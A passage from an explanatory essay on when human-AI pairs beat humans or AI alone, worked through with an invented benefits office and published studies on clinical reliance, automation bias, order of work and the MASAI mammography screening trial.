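The invented office can show how a pair improves on its officers and still falls short of its AI. Suppose that the officer and the AI share more errors than in the first section's calculation, and that their separate answers to 1,000 claims turn out like this:

| (invented figures) | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 780 | 70 | 850 |
| Officer wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
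| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 970 claims right, missing only the 30 that both get wrong. Real officers will sometimes believe the wrong one. Let *a* be the share of the 120 claims on which the officer gives way to the AI when only the AI is right, and *b* the share of the 70 on which she holds firm when only she is right. If the pair keeps every answer on which they agree, the number of correct decisions is

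780 + 120*a* + 70*b*.

With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.5, this gives 780 + 84 + 35 = 899. The officers have improved by 49 claims, but the AI alone would have got one more right. (The next section deals with how to measure *a* and *b*.)

To beat the AI, the pair needs 780 + 120*a* + 70*b* > 900, which simplifies to

70*b* > 120(1 − *a*).

The left side counts the officers' correct overrides and the right side their incorrect ones, which are 35 and 36 in the example. The pair easily meets the condition for beating the officers alone, 120*a* > 70(1 − *b*), since 84 > 35. This is why augmentation is much more common than synergy when the AI is stronger than the human.

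Rearranging the condition shows that *b* ÷ (1 − *a*) must exceed 120 ÷ 70, or about 1.71. To achieve synergy, the officer must therefore be more than about 1.71 times as likely to hold firm when she is right as when she is wrong. In the example she is 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67 times as likely, which is slightly too low. An officer who cannot tell the two situations apart has a ratio of 1, and the best she can do is accept every proposal. Asking her to override more or less often will not produce synergy unless she also gets better at choosing when to override.

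A test on 1,000 claims could not reliably distinguish a score of 899 from one of 900. The pair and the AI differ on 71 claims, so chance could easily shift the difference between their scores by about 17 in either direction (twice the square root of 71). Even the pair from the first section, which scored 910 with 30 right overrides and 20 wrong ones, would need a test of at least 2,000 claims to distinguish its lead from chance.

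### The formal conditions and seven clinical datasets

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general form of this result. If the pair never abandons an answer on which the human and the AI agree, synergy occurs exactly when two conditions hold. *Human Correction* means that when the human overrides the AI, she is right more often than wrong. *Algorithmic Correction* means that when she gives way to the AI, the AI is right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the human overall, Human Correction is enough, because Algorithmic Correction then follows.

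Real pairs sometimes abandon a shared answer. For example, the officer and the AI might both favour a refusal until she rereads the file and changes her mind. The full theorem accounts for this by subtracting the shared right answers that the pair changes to wrong ones and adding the shared wrong answers that it changes to right ones. The gains from correction must outweigh any net loss from these changes.

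Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
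| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Synergy appeared in the last three, where the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overrode it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

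Their counts suggest instead that clinicians lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. On the knee scans, radiologists held firm in 202 of the 223 cases where only they were right (91%), so they were willing to disagree with the AI. But they gave way in only 46 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right (16%). In the other three failures, clinicians held firm about 85% of the time when only they were right, and gave way only 34% to 41% of the time when only the AI was right. The evidence is limited because the researchers used a simulated AI in five of the seven datasets, but it shows why an office needs to know both *a* and *b* before it decides how to retrain its staff.

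### Correlated errors

Even the best judge of when to trust the AI cannot rescue a claim that both she and the AI get wrong. The more their errors overlap, the fewer chances they have to correct each other. The next table keeps the officers at 850 and the AI at 900, and changes only the overlap:

| Claims both get wrong (invented) | Correlation of errors | Claims only the officer gets right | Best possible result | Pair with *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.5 |
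|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 85 | 985 | 902 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 70 | 970 | 899 |
| 60 | 0.42 | 40 | 940 | 893 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0 | 900 | 885 |

If her errors were unrelated to the AI's, the same officer who fell just short of the AI would beat it. At a correlation of 0.79, she is never right when the AI is wrong, so the pair cannot outperform the AI however well she chooses between their answers.

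*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on error correlation for pairs that settle disagreements by confidence. If both members are 80% accurate, the pair can outperform them only if their error correlation is below 0.8. The formula is exact only for equally good members who do little better than guessing, so an office should not use 0.8 as a target. The direction of the effect matters more than the figure. The limit falls as the members become more accurate, because they have fewer errors left for each other to correct.

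*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result by analysing the information each side uses. Synergy is possible only if an improving AI becomes good enough to help the human before it becomes good enough to replace her. The more their information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability that allows synergy. People can also make the pair's decisions worse by counting the same evidence twice. An officer who reads a low income on a payslip and then sees the AI cite it may think she has two reasons to refuse when she has only one. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2023 study found that radiologists treated an AI's signal as independent of their own.

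Changing the AI's instructions may not solve this. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models did not meet the conditions for synergy on several forecasting benchmarks, and that prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had limited effect. An office has more control over what its officers know. An officer who phones the claimant may learn something that the AI could not have found in the file.

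### Objections to synergy as a yardstick

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy should not be the standard for judging a pair. They point out that it lacks a clear theoretical basis and can be measured only once the right answers are known, so an officer cannot use it to decide whom to believe about the claim in front of her. Synergy also shows only how the pair compares with the human or the AI alone. If the officers were right 55% of the time, the AI 60% and the pair 65%, the pair would have synergy but still be too inaccurate to be useful. An overall gain can also hide a loss for one group of claimants.

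Synergy also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it. The net gain, Δ − *λc*, includes both. Here Δ is the reduction in errors compared with the better member alone, *c* is the time and other resources used in working together, and *λ* is the smallest improvement per unit of *c* that the institution considers worthwhile. With the officer times assumed earlier (600 claims at 15 minutes and 400 at 90), the benefits office spends 750 hours a month on review. If the pair gets 910 claims right and the AI alone 900, each additional correct decision takes 75 hours. Whether that is too much depends on what a wrong refusal does to a claimant, which the office has to settle before it can choose *λ*.

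Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy is evidence that a way of working is reliable, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A pair that always followed an AI that never made mistakes would be perfectly reliable, but it could not outperform the AI. They therefore advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement.

This is a good argument against using synergy as a pass mark, but the test still needs the AI-alone arm. Without it, the office could not calculate Δ or know how much accuracy it gains or loses by keeping its officers involved.

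### Reasons to keep a less accurate human

In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar ask why people should be involved at all if they could do as well or better by simply following the AI. They set aside the ethical and legal reasons, which can be strong, but each of those reasons requires something specific of the human beyond being present. Where an organisation has no such reason and the AI does better alone, Margondai and colleagues recommend automating the work openly.

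If a claimant has a right to a human decision, the officer needs the authority to change the outcome and has to consider what the claimant has put forward. She does not need to be more accurate than the AI, but she cannot simply adopt its answer, as the bank employees did with SCHUFA's credit scores. Many organisations may be unable to meet even this standard. A 2022 survey of 41 government policies on human oversight, which Margondai and colleagues cite, concluded that people largely cannot do what such policies require, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

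People are needed to make value judgments at a different point in the process. Someone has to decide whether wrongly refusing rent money is worse than wrongly paying it, and by how much. Margondai and colleagues distinguish setting these preferences from the skill of checking an AI's output. The head of the benefits office can set the priorities once and review them regularly, with advice from claimants and officers. The need for value judgments justifies human control over the rules, but it does not by itself justify having an officer read all 1,000 claims.

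Accountability requires a person who can explain the decision and correct it. That person needs access to the original file, enough time to read it and the power to reverse the outcome.

The reason that depends most on test results is preventing **rare, serious errors**. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a less accurate human may still be worth having if she prevents a few very harmful mistakes, and they suggest weighting errors by the harm they do. Suppose that 10 of the AI's 100 errors would each lead to an eviction, and that the office counts an eviction as 20 ordinary errors. The AI alone then has a weighted total of 90 + 10 × 20 = 290. The pair makes 101 errors, but if the officer prevents five of the evictions and causes none, its total is 96 + 5 × 20 = 196. If five of her wrong overrides lead to evictions, the pair's total rises to 291, one more than the AI's.

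This reason holds only if the officer is good at recognising these particular claims, and her overall accuracy is weak evidence of that. Ten such errors in 1,000 claims are also too few to measure how well she recognises them. The office would need a separate test with perhaps 100 past claims that put someone's home at risk, mixed with ordinary ones so that officers cannot tell which they are looking at.

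## Measuring how far the human follows the AI when it is wrong

The previous section's formula used two shares: how often the officer gives way when only the AI is right (*a*), and how often she holds firm when only she is right (*b*). The office can't work out either share from the finished letters alone. To measure them, it has to know what she would have decided before she saw the AI's proposal.

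### Three answers for every claim

The officer first reads the file and records her own answer. She then sees the AI's proposal and records a final answer. After the test, the office compares all three answers with the correct outcome. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, call the resulting combinations *reliance patterns*.

When the office can only grant or refuse a claim, the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. The table shows them for an invented test of 50 claims, 20 of which the AI gets wrong. Each code lists the three answers in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

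| Code | What happens | What it counts as | Claims (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1 | Officer and AI agree on the right answer, and she keeps it | Agreement | 20 |
| 1-1-0 | She drops a right answer that the AI shares | Self-made error | 0 |
| 0-1-1 | The AI's advice corrects her | Beneficial reliance | 6 |
| 0-1-0 | She rejects right advice | Algorithm aversion | 4 |
| 1-0-1 | She rejects wrong advice | Justified override | 8 |
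| 1-0-0 | Wrong advice talks her out of a right answer | Automation bias | 4 |
| 0-0-1 | Both start wrong, and she finds the right answer | Independent correction | 1 |
| 0-0-0 | Both are wrong, and she stays wrong | Shared error | 7 |

Names for these patterns vary so much that it is safer to compare studies by the codes. For 0-1-0, some papers use "conservatism bias" and others "self-anchoring bias". *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists algorithmic aversion as the bias behind 1-0-1, although rejecting the advice was the right thing to do in that case. The codes also don't record why someone rejected the advice. An officer who rejects correct advice may distrust machines, or she may be just as stubborn with her colleagues. The office could find out by presenting some of the AI's proposals as a colleague's.

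### The two error rates

As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. That leaves 22 of the 50 claims:

- On 12 claims only the officer was right at first, and she gave way on 4. Her automation bias rate is 4 ÷ 12 = 33%, which is 1 − *b*.
- On 10 claims only the AI was right, and she rejected its advice on 4. Her algorithm aversion rate is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%, which is 1 − *a*.

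Many studies record only the final answer, so they count every accepted error as over-reliance and every rejected right answer as under-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises this practice. In the invented test, the officer accepted 11 of the AI's 20 errors (55%) and rejected 4 of its 30 right answers (13%). On 7 of those 11 claims her own first answer was wrong too, so curing her automation bias completely would prevent only 4 of the accepted errors. When she and the AI disagreed, she was slightly more likely to go wrong by ignoring it. A manager who saw only the final figures would miss this and conclude that she trusts the AI far too much. The 55% still matters to claimants, because it is the share of the AI's errors that end up in a letter.

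Campagner and colleagues use a different measure. They divide the odds of the harmful pattern by the odds of its beneficial counterpart, both taken over all *N* cases. For automation bias, writing *n* for the number of cases with a given code, that is

[*n*(1-0-0) ÷ (*N* − *n*(1-0-0))] × [(*N* − *n*(1-0-1)) ÷ *n*(1-0-1)].

The invented test gives (4 ÷ 46) × (42 ÷ 8) = 0.46. A value close to or below 1 is read as no significant sign of automation bias. That is too lenient for a benefits office, because a value of 1 means that wrong advice turns half of the officer's right answers into wrong ones. The plain rate is easier to act on.

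Fifty claims are far too few, whichever measure the office chooses. With 4 cases out of 12, the true automation bias rate could be from about 10% to 65%. To know it to within 10 points, the office would need almost 100 claims on which only the officer is right. The ordinary mix in the previous section has 70 of these per 1,000, so the office would have to test about 1,400 claims. It can shorten the test by adding past claims that the AI got wrong, but if it adds too many, officers will notice and become more careful than they are in their normal work.

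Asking for a first answer can also change what the officer does next. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, class this "human-first" order as a way of inhibiting the use of AI, because it deliberately adds friction. In the invented office the AI's draft normally comes first, so a test with first answers may understate the officers' automation bias. A second set of claims, presented in the normal order, would provide a check. If officers end up right on 45% of the AI's errors when they answer first and on 30% when they don't, the test flatters them. (The next section considers the human-first order as a remedy.)

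### Pairs and groups solving puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, used reliance patterns to ask whether a group resists bad advice better than one person does. They split 46 master's students into 22 human-AI pairs and six groups of four. Everyone had three minutes for each of 19 logic puzzles and spent the first minute answering alone. Students paired with the AI then had two minutes with its advice. Some groups saw the advice and discussed it for two minutes, while others discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer before seeing the advice.

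The AI was a mock chatbot with scripted answers and explanations. It was right on 13 of the 19 puzzles (68.4%). To build trust, the researchers made its first nine answers correct. It then gave wrong answers to puzzles 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 19, so it was wrong on six of the last ten.

| | Before the AI's advice | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | – | 69.1% |
| Groups that saw the AI's advice first | 57.9% | 78.9% |
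| Groups that discussed first | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The pairs performed about as well as the AI. Both kinds of group did better than the AI, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.109 and *p* = 0.300). People in groups showed less automation bias than people working alone with the AI, and were about as likely to reject correct advice. Groups that discussed first showed less automation bias than the other groups, but rejected more correct advice.

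In the groups that discussed first in Natali and colleagues' study, combining the members' individual answers gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and the step with the AI reduced them to 19. That last step included another minute of discussion, so the AI may not account for all 13 errors removed, but the first discussion removed only 6. These counts fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful booster of human performance.

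This is weak evidence for how a benefits office should work. The participants were students, the puzzles had nothing to do with their jobs, and the AI was a script. The paper reports six groups, although its error counts and statistical tests fit seven, and either number is small. The groups that saw the AI's advice first had not yet agreed on a joint answer, so the researchers constructed one by averaging the members' answers, weighted by confidence. A group could therefore score as having abandoned an answer it had never adopted. The lower automation bias in groups is a reason to run a larger trial with professionals.

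### Wrong advice in medicine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
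|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, lost more than a third of their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it wrongly suggested a more serious category.

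The radiologists never rated the same mammograms without the AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging notes in its report on the study. These drops are therefore not automation bias rates, because nobody can tell how many of the wrong ratings replaced a right one and how many the radiologists would have made anyway. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not carry over directly to practice. A radiologist whose real AI is wrong once in 50 images has less reason to suspect it than one who sees 12 errors in 40, but also has far fewer occasions to be misled.

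A smaller study, published in July 2026, included the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less intensively, with 0.44 eye fixations per second instead of 0.47.

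When the AI marked something harmless, however, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% when they read alone. The screen also showed the AI's suspicion score for each area, and a low score may have reassured them. Since this was a pilot study with ten readers, who always read unaided first, the exact figures may not hold. But the difference between the two kinds of error is relevant to the invented benefits office. An officer may well question a warning that the AI raises about a claim, but without a warning she has nothing to question and may look less closely at the file. The office should therefore record "no warning" as advice, and its test should include claims where the AI overlooked something. Long automated tasks give an AI many more chances to overlook something, as a later section explains.

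*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT-4o, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, each doctor diagnosed six cases. Half the doctors received advice without errors, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice.

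The newsletter gives the loss as 14 points, although the averages differ by 11.6, so the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. If all of the loss came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. Here too, the design cannot separate two kinds of harm. Some doctors may have given up a right diagnosis, while others may have had no diagnosis of their own and missed the good advice that the comparison group received. Recording each doctor's first diagnosis would have distinguished the two harms.

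A study of 223 health professionals compared decisions made with AI advice against a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises the study as finding that correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. The tenfold figure must refer to odds, because a probability that starts above 10% cannot grow tenfold.

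Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. They trained a classifier to tell apart the notes of doctors who had and had not received the chatbot's material, and it did hardly better than guessing. The doctors apparently did not adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the test covered all patients, and most advice is presumably sound, so a doctor who follows the chatbot only in the few cases where it is wrong would barely affect the classifier's accuracy.

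Researchers still disagree about who is most likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. One theory predicts that people with little experience of a task rely on automation too much, which fits the mammography results. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, calls the wider literature inconclusive and finds the evidence on time pressure similarly mixed. An office therefore cannot assume that senior staff are safe or that a lighter workload would solve the problem.

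### When people ignore good advice

A second body of research finds that people follow the AI too little. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that AI is now accurate enough that automation bias is no longer the main problem. In baggage screening, face matching and sports betting, people with an AI's help often did worse than the AI did, or could have done, alone. The article suggests that people want to contribute something, underestimate the AI's accuracy, and discount advice because it comes from a machine.

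Campagner and colleagues measured both faults in four medical studies that recorded clinicians' first answers. The last two columns use the odds ratio described earlier, so a value of 1 means the harmful pattern was as common as its beneficial counterpart.

| Study | Final agreement with AI | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
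| Heart traces | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Knee scans | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 |

As in the clinical datasets of the previous section, clinicians usually kept a right answer, but on the knee scans and in endoscopy they also tended to keep a wrong one. Some researchers worked on both analyses, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The X-ray row is the least certain because it is based on seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

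Wrong advice did little damage in these four studies and a lot in the mammography experiments, probably in part because of the order of work. The clinicians in the four studies had already committed to an answer, whereas Dratsch's radiologists gave their ratings with the AI's suggestion in front of them. Early experience may matter too. Dratsch's and Natali's experiments both began with an unbroken run of correct advice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people's first interactions with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. An office that tries out its AI on easy claims could accidentally produce the same effect.

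The In-Mind article is right that a better AI gives people more chances to reject good advice and fewer to accept bad advice. But automation bias is not necessarily the smaller problem. In the invented office, where the AI is right on 90% of claims, the officers of the previous section lose 36 claims a month by rejecting right advice and 35 by following wrong advice. A general instruction to trust the AI more would reduce the first loss and increase the second.

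### Bias that stays after the advice has gone

The method assumes that an officer's first answer is independent of the AI. This may no longer be true after the officer has spent months reading the AI's drafts. She may have learned from them what a "typical" refusal looks like, and apply that idea before the AI has proposed anything.

Experiments show that an AI can change what people think as well as what they decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which participants wrote with a chatbot's help. The chatbot shifted the opinions in their texts towards its suggestions and shifted the writers' own opinions too.

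Checking the AI's work does not reliably undo this effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. After checking, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Extra guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims did not help overall.

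A likely cause, named in the paper's title, is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An officer who has read that a claimant earns too much will open the file looking for a high wage. If she finds one, she may not check whether it was a monthly figure or whether the job has since ended. Recchia and colleagues deliberately tested people without expert knowledge, so an officer who knows the rules may do better. They also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and errors in a stronger model's answers are probably harder to find.

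These two experiments concern opinions and confidence, so they do not prove that officers will repeat an AI's mistakes months later. The benefits office should still look for the problem, because the automation bias rate can improve while it gets worse. Suppose the office repeats its test after six months with another 20 claims that the AI gets wrong:

| Claims the AI gets wrong (invented figures) | First month | Sixth month |
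|---|---|---|
| Officer's first answer is right | 12 | 6 |
| She then gives way to the AI | 4 | 1 |
| Automation bias rate | 33% | 17% |
| Officer's first answer is also wrong | 8 | 14 |
| She then finds the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| AI errors that reach a letter | 11 | 14 |

The automation bias rate has halved, yet more errors get through. The officer switches to the AI's wrong answer less often because she now makes more of the same mistakes before seeing its answer, and these count as shared errors (0-0-0). To detect this, the office needs to track how often first answers are right on the claims the AI gets wrong. A fall in that rate could also mean that the second set of claims was harder, so officers who have not worked with the AI should answer the same claims for comparison.

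Discrimination is also likely to go unnoticed when the human and the AI make the same error. Suppose the AI treats the irregular income of self-employed claimants as a steady wage. If the officers make the same assumption, they will agree with its wrong refusals, and neither error rate will show the problem. The office should therefore count all eight patterns separately for each group of claimants, because the automation bias rate for the self-employed could be low even if most of their cases were 0-0-0.

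An officer's own bias can also make her less able to resist the AI's bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* examines how *base rate neglect*, people's tendency to ignore how common each outcome is, interacts with the bias an AI learns from uneven training data. If the benefits office should grant nine out of ten claims of a certain type, a proposed refusal deserves extra scrutiny. An officer who ignores the base rate won't give it that scrutiny, and the AI may propose too many refusals for that same type.

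### Why a trust score hides both errors

Many organisations ask their staff how much they trust the AI and report the average, instead of measuring how far staff follow it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues define trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and one can rise while the other falls. In Natali's experiment, trust in the AI rose among both pairs and groups, even though it had been wrong on six of the last ten puzzles. Members of groups reported more trust at the end than people working alone, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice less often.

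Averages create a further problem. If one officer accepts everything and another rejects everything, their average trust score is moderate and looks healthy. Replacing the questionnaire with a count of how often officers agree with the AI does not solve this. Take two invented officers who start with the same answers to the 50 test claims and keep every answer that the AI shares:

| (invented figures) | Officer A | Officer B |
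|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when only it is right | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Follows the AI when only she is right | 1 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 39 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Right first answers | 32 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Right final answers | 41 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Both officers change their minds 11 times and agree with the AI on 78% of claims, but Officer A gains nine right answers from the AI's advice and Officer B loses nine. The contrast is milder in the medical studies. Final agreement was almost identical on the knee scans (71%) and the spinal X-rays (72%), but clinicians rejected right advice far more often than they accepted it on the knee scans and not on the X-rays.

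More elaborate single scores can also mislead. Campagner and colleagues also calculate "appropriate influence", which is meant to measure whether people rely on an AI more sensibly than they would by chance. In the X-ray study, the AI's advice halved the odds of an error, the largest improvement of the four, yet the score was −0.22, worse than chance. This may be partly because the formula also depends on whether people's confidence rises or falls when they agree with the AI. A head of office who saw only that score might withdraw an AI that was preventing mistakes.

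## Arranging the order of work, the explanations and the division of labour

Telling officers to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. The office therefore has more to gain from changing how officers and the AI work together: who answers first, which claims get a second review, what the AI shows on the screen, and how much effort it takes to accept a proposal.

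### Who answers first

In an *AI-first* arrangement, the officer sees the AI's proposal together with the file. This order is faster because she makes only one judgement per claim. It risks *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. The radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment worked in this order, and their accuracy was far lower when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

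The *human-first* order, which the reliance test uses, gives the office an independent judgement to compare with the AI's. But people can also anchor on their own answer, especially once they have committed to it.

Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders directly in two of their four medical studies. In one, fourteen radiologists classified 240 knee scans, half in each order, with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the other, 44 participants, randomly assigned to one order, read heart traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was higher with the AI-first order in both studies, at 84% versus 77% on the knee scans and 82% versus 66% on the heart traces.

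In the human-first order, the radiologists hardly improved on their unaided 76%, probably because they rarely gave up a first answer, as their reliance patterns showed. In the AI-first order, readers did better than the AI alone in both studies, so they can't simply have copied its answers.

These results count against human-first as a general remedy, but they don't show that AI-first is safe. Without a first answer from the human, nobody can tell how often people abandoned a right answer because of the AI. The AI was also more accurate than the readers in both studies, which is when sticking to one's own answer reduces accuracy most.

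Human-first can also require much more staff time. An officer's first answer is independent only if she has read the original file, because an AI-written summary would already have influenced her. Suppose a claim in the quick queue takes 15 minutes with the summary and an hour without it. The 600 claims in that queue would then add 450 hours a month to the office's present 750, the equivalent of three more officers.

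Another method keeps the judgements separate with less work. The officer decides without seeing the AI's answer, and software compares the two answers. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second officer judges the claim without seeing either answer, and her decision is final. Cabitza and colleagues call this *displacement*, and it had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies.

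| Task | AI alone | AI first | Human first | Second person settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Heart traces | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | not tested | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy | 82% | not tested | 80% | 85% |

The researchers simulated the arrangement in the last column by drawing a second participant's first answer at random. A real second reader would know that she sees only disputed cases, which might change how she judges them. The method fails when participants are often wrong on their own. On the heart traces, they were right little more than half the time, so a second participant was a poor judge of disputed cases.

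If everyone's errors were unrelated, the accuracy of this arrangement would be

*HA* + *HD*,

where *H* is the accuracy of each human, *A* that of the AI, and *D* the share of cases on which the first human and the AI disagree. The first term covers cases where they agree and are right, and the second covers disputes that the second human settles correctly. For the invented office, with *H* = 0.85, *A* = 0.90 and *D* = 0.22, that gives 0.765 + 0.187 = 95.2%.

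This is too optimistic, because disputed claims tend to be hard for everyone. For endoscopy, the same reasoning predicted 89%, but the simulation with real answers gave 85%. In the more realistic office, the officer and the AI disagree on 190 claims, and the AI is right on 120 of them and the officer on 70. The second officer has to settle more than 120 of the 190 correctly (63%) for the arrangement to beat the AI alone. The office can check this in advance by giving a sample of disputed past claims to officers who have not seen them. The arrangement needs 1,190 judgements a month, compared with 2,000 in the human-first order, where the officer judges every claim twice. Neither arrangement is likely to catch many of the 30 claims on which the officer and the AI are both wrong.

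### Dividing the cases: the MASAI trial

Officer and AI need not both judge every claim with the same care. The meta-analyses offer only weak evidence that dividing the work helps, but a large Swedish trial has tested one way of doing it. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

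1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score below 10, and two read those that score 10.
3. Radiologists can see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marks suspicious areas, but the marks stay hidden until the radiologist switches them on at the end of her reading.
4. The AI flags the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is obviously a false alarm.
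5. The radiologists decide whom to recall, and can take difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

The procedure therefore mixes the two orders, since the radiologist sees the score before reading the images and the marks afterwards. The researchers deliberately showed the score early and called the effect a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms if they know that cancer is rare among low-scoring images, and miss fewer cancers if they know that it is more common among high-scoring ones.

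The most important outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this number in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* after the follow-up ended.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
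| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial was designed to show that the rate of interval cancers was not more than 20% higher with AI support, and it did. The rate was 12% lower (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which may be a true reduction but could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41).

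The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive early cancers, which is reassuring. Later screening rounds would show how much women gained from the earlier detection.

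The radiologists still used their own judgement, recalling only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Most were very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so a less experienced team might defer more.

MASAI shows that the new procedure did at least as well as the old one, but the trial had no AI-alone arm, so it does not show that the procedure achieved synergy. It also tested the scores, the marks and the single readings as a package, with one AI product and one make of machine. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues think the workflow may explain part of the gap, but the software differed as well.

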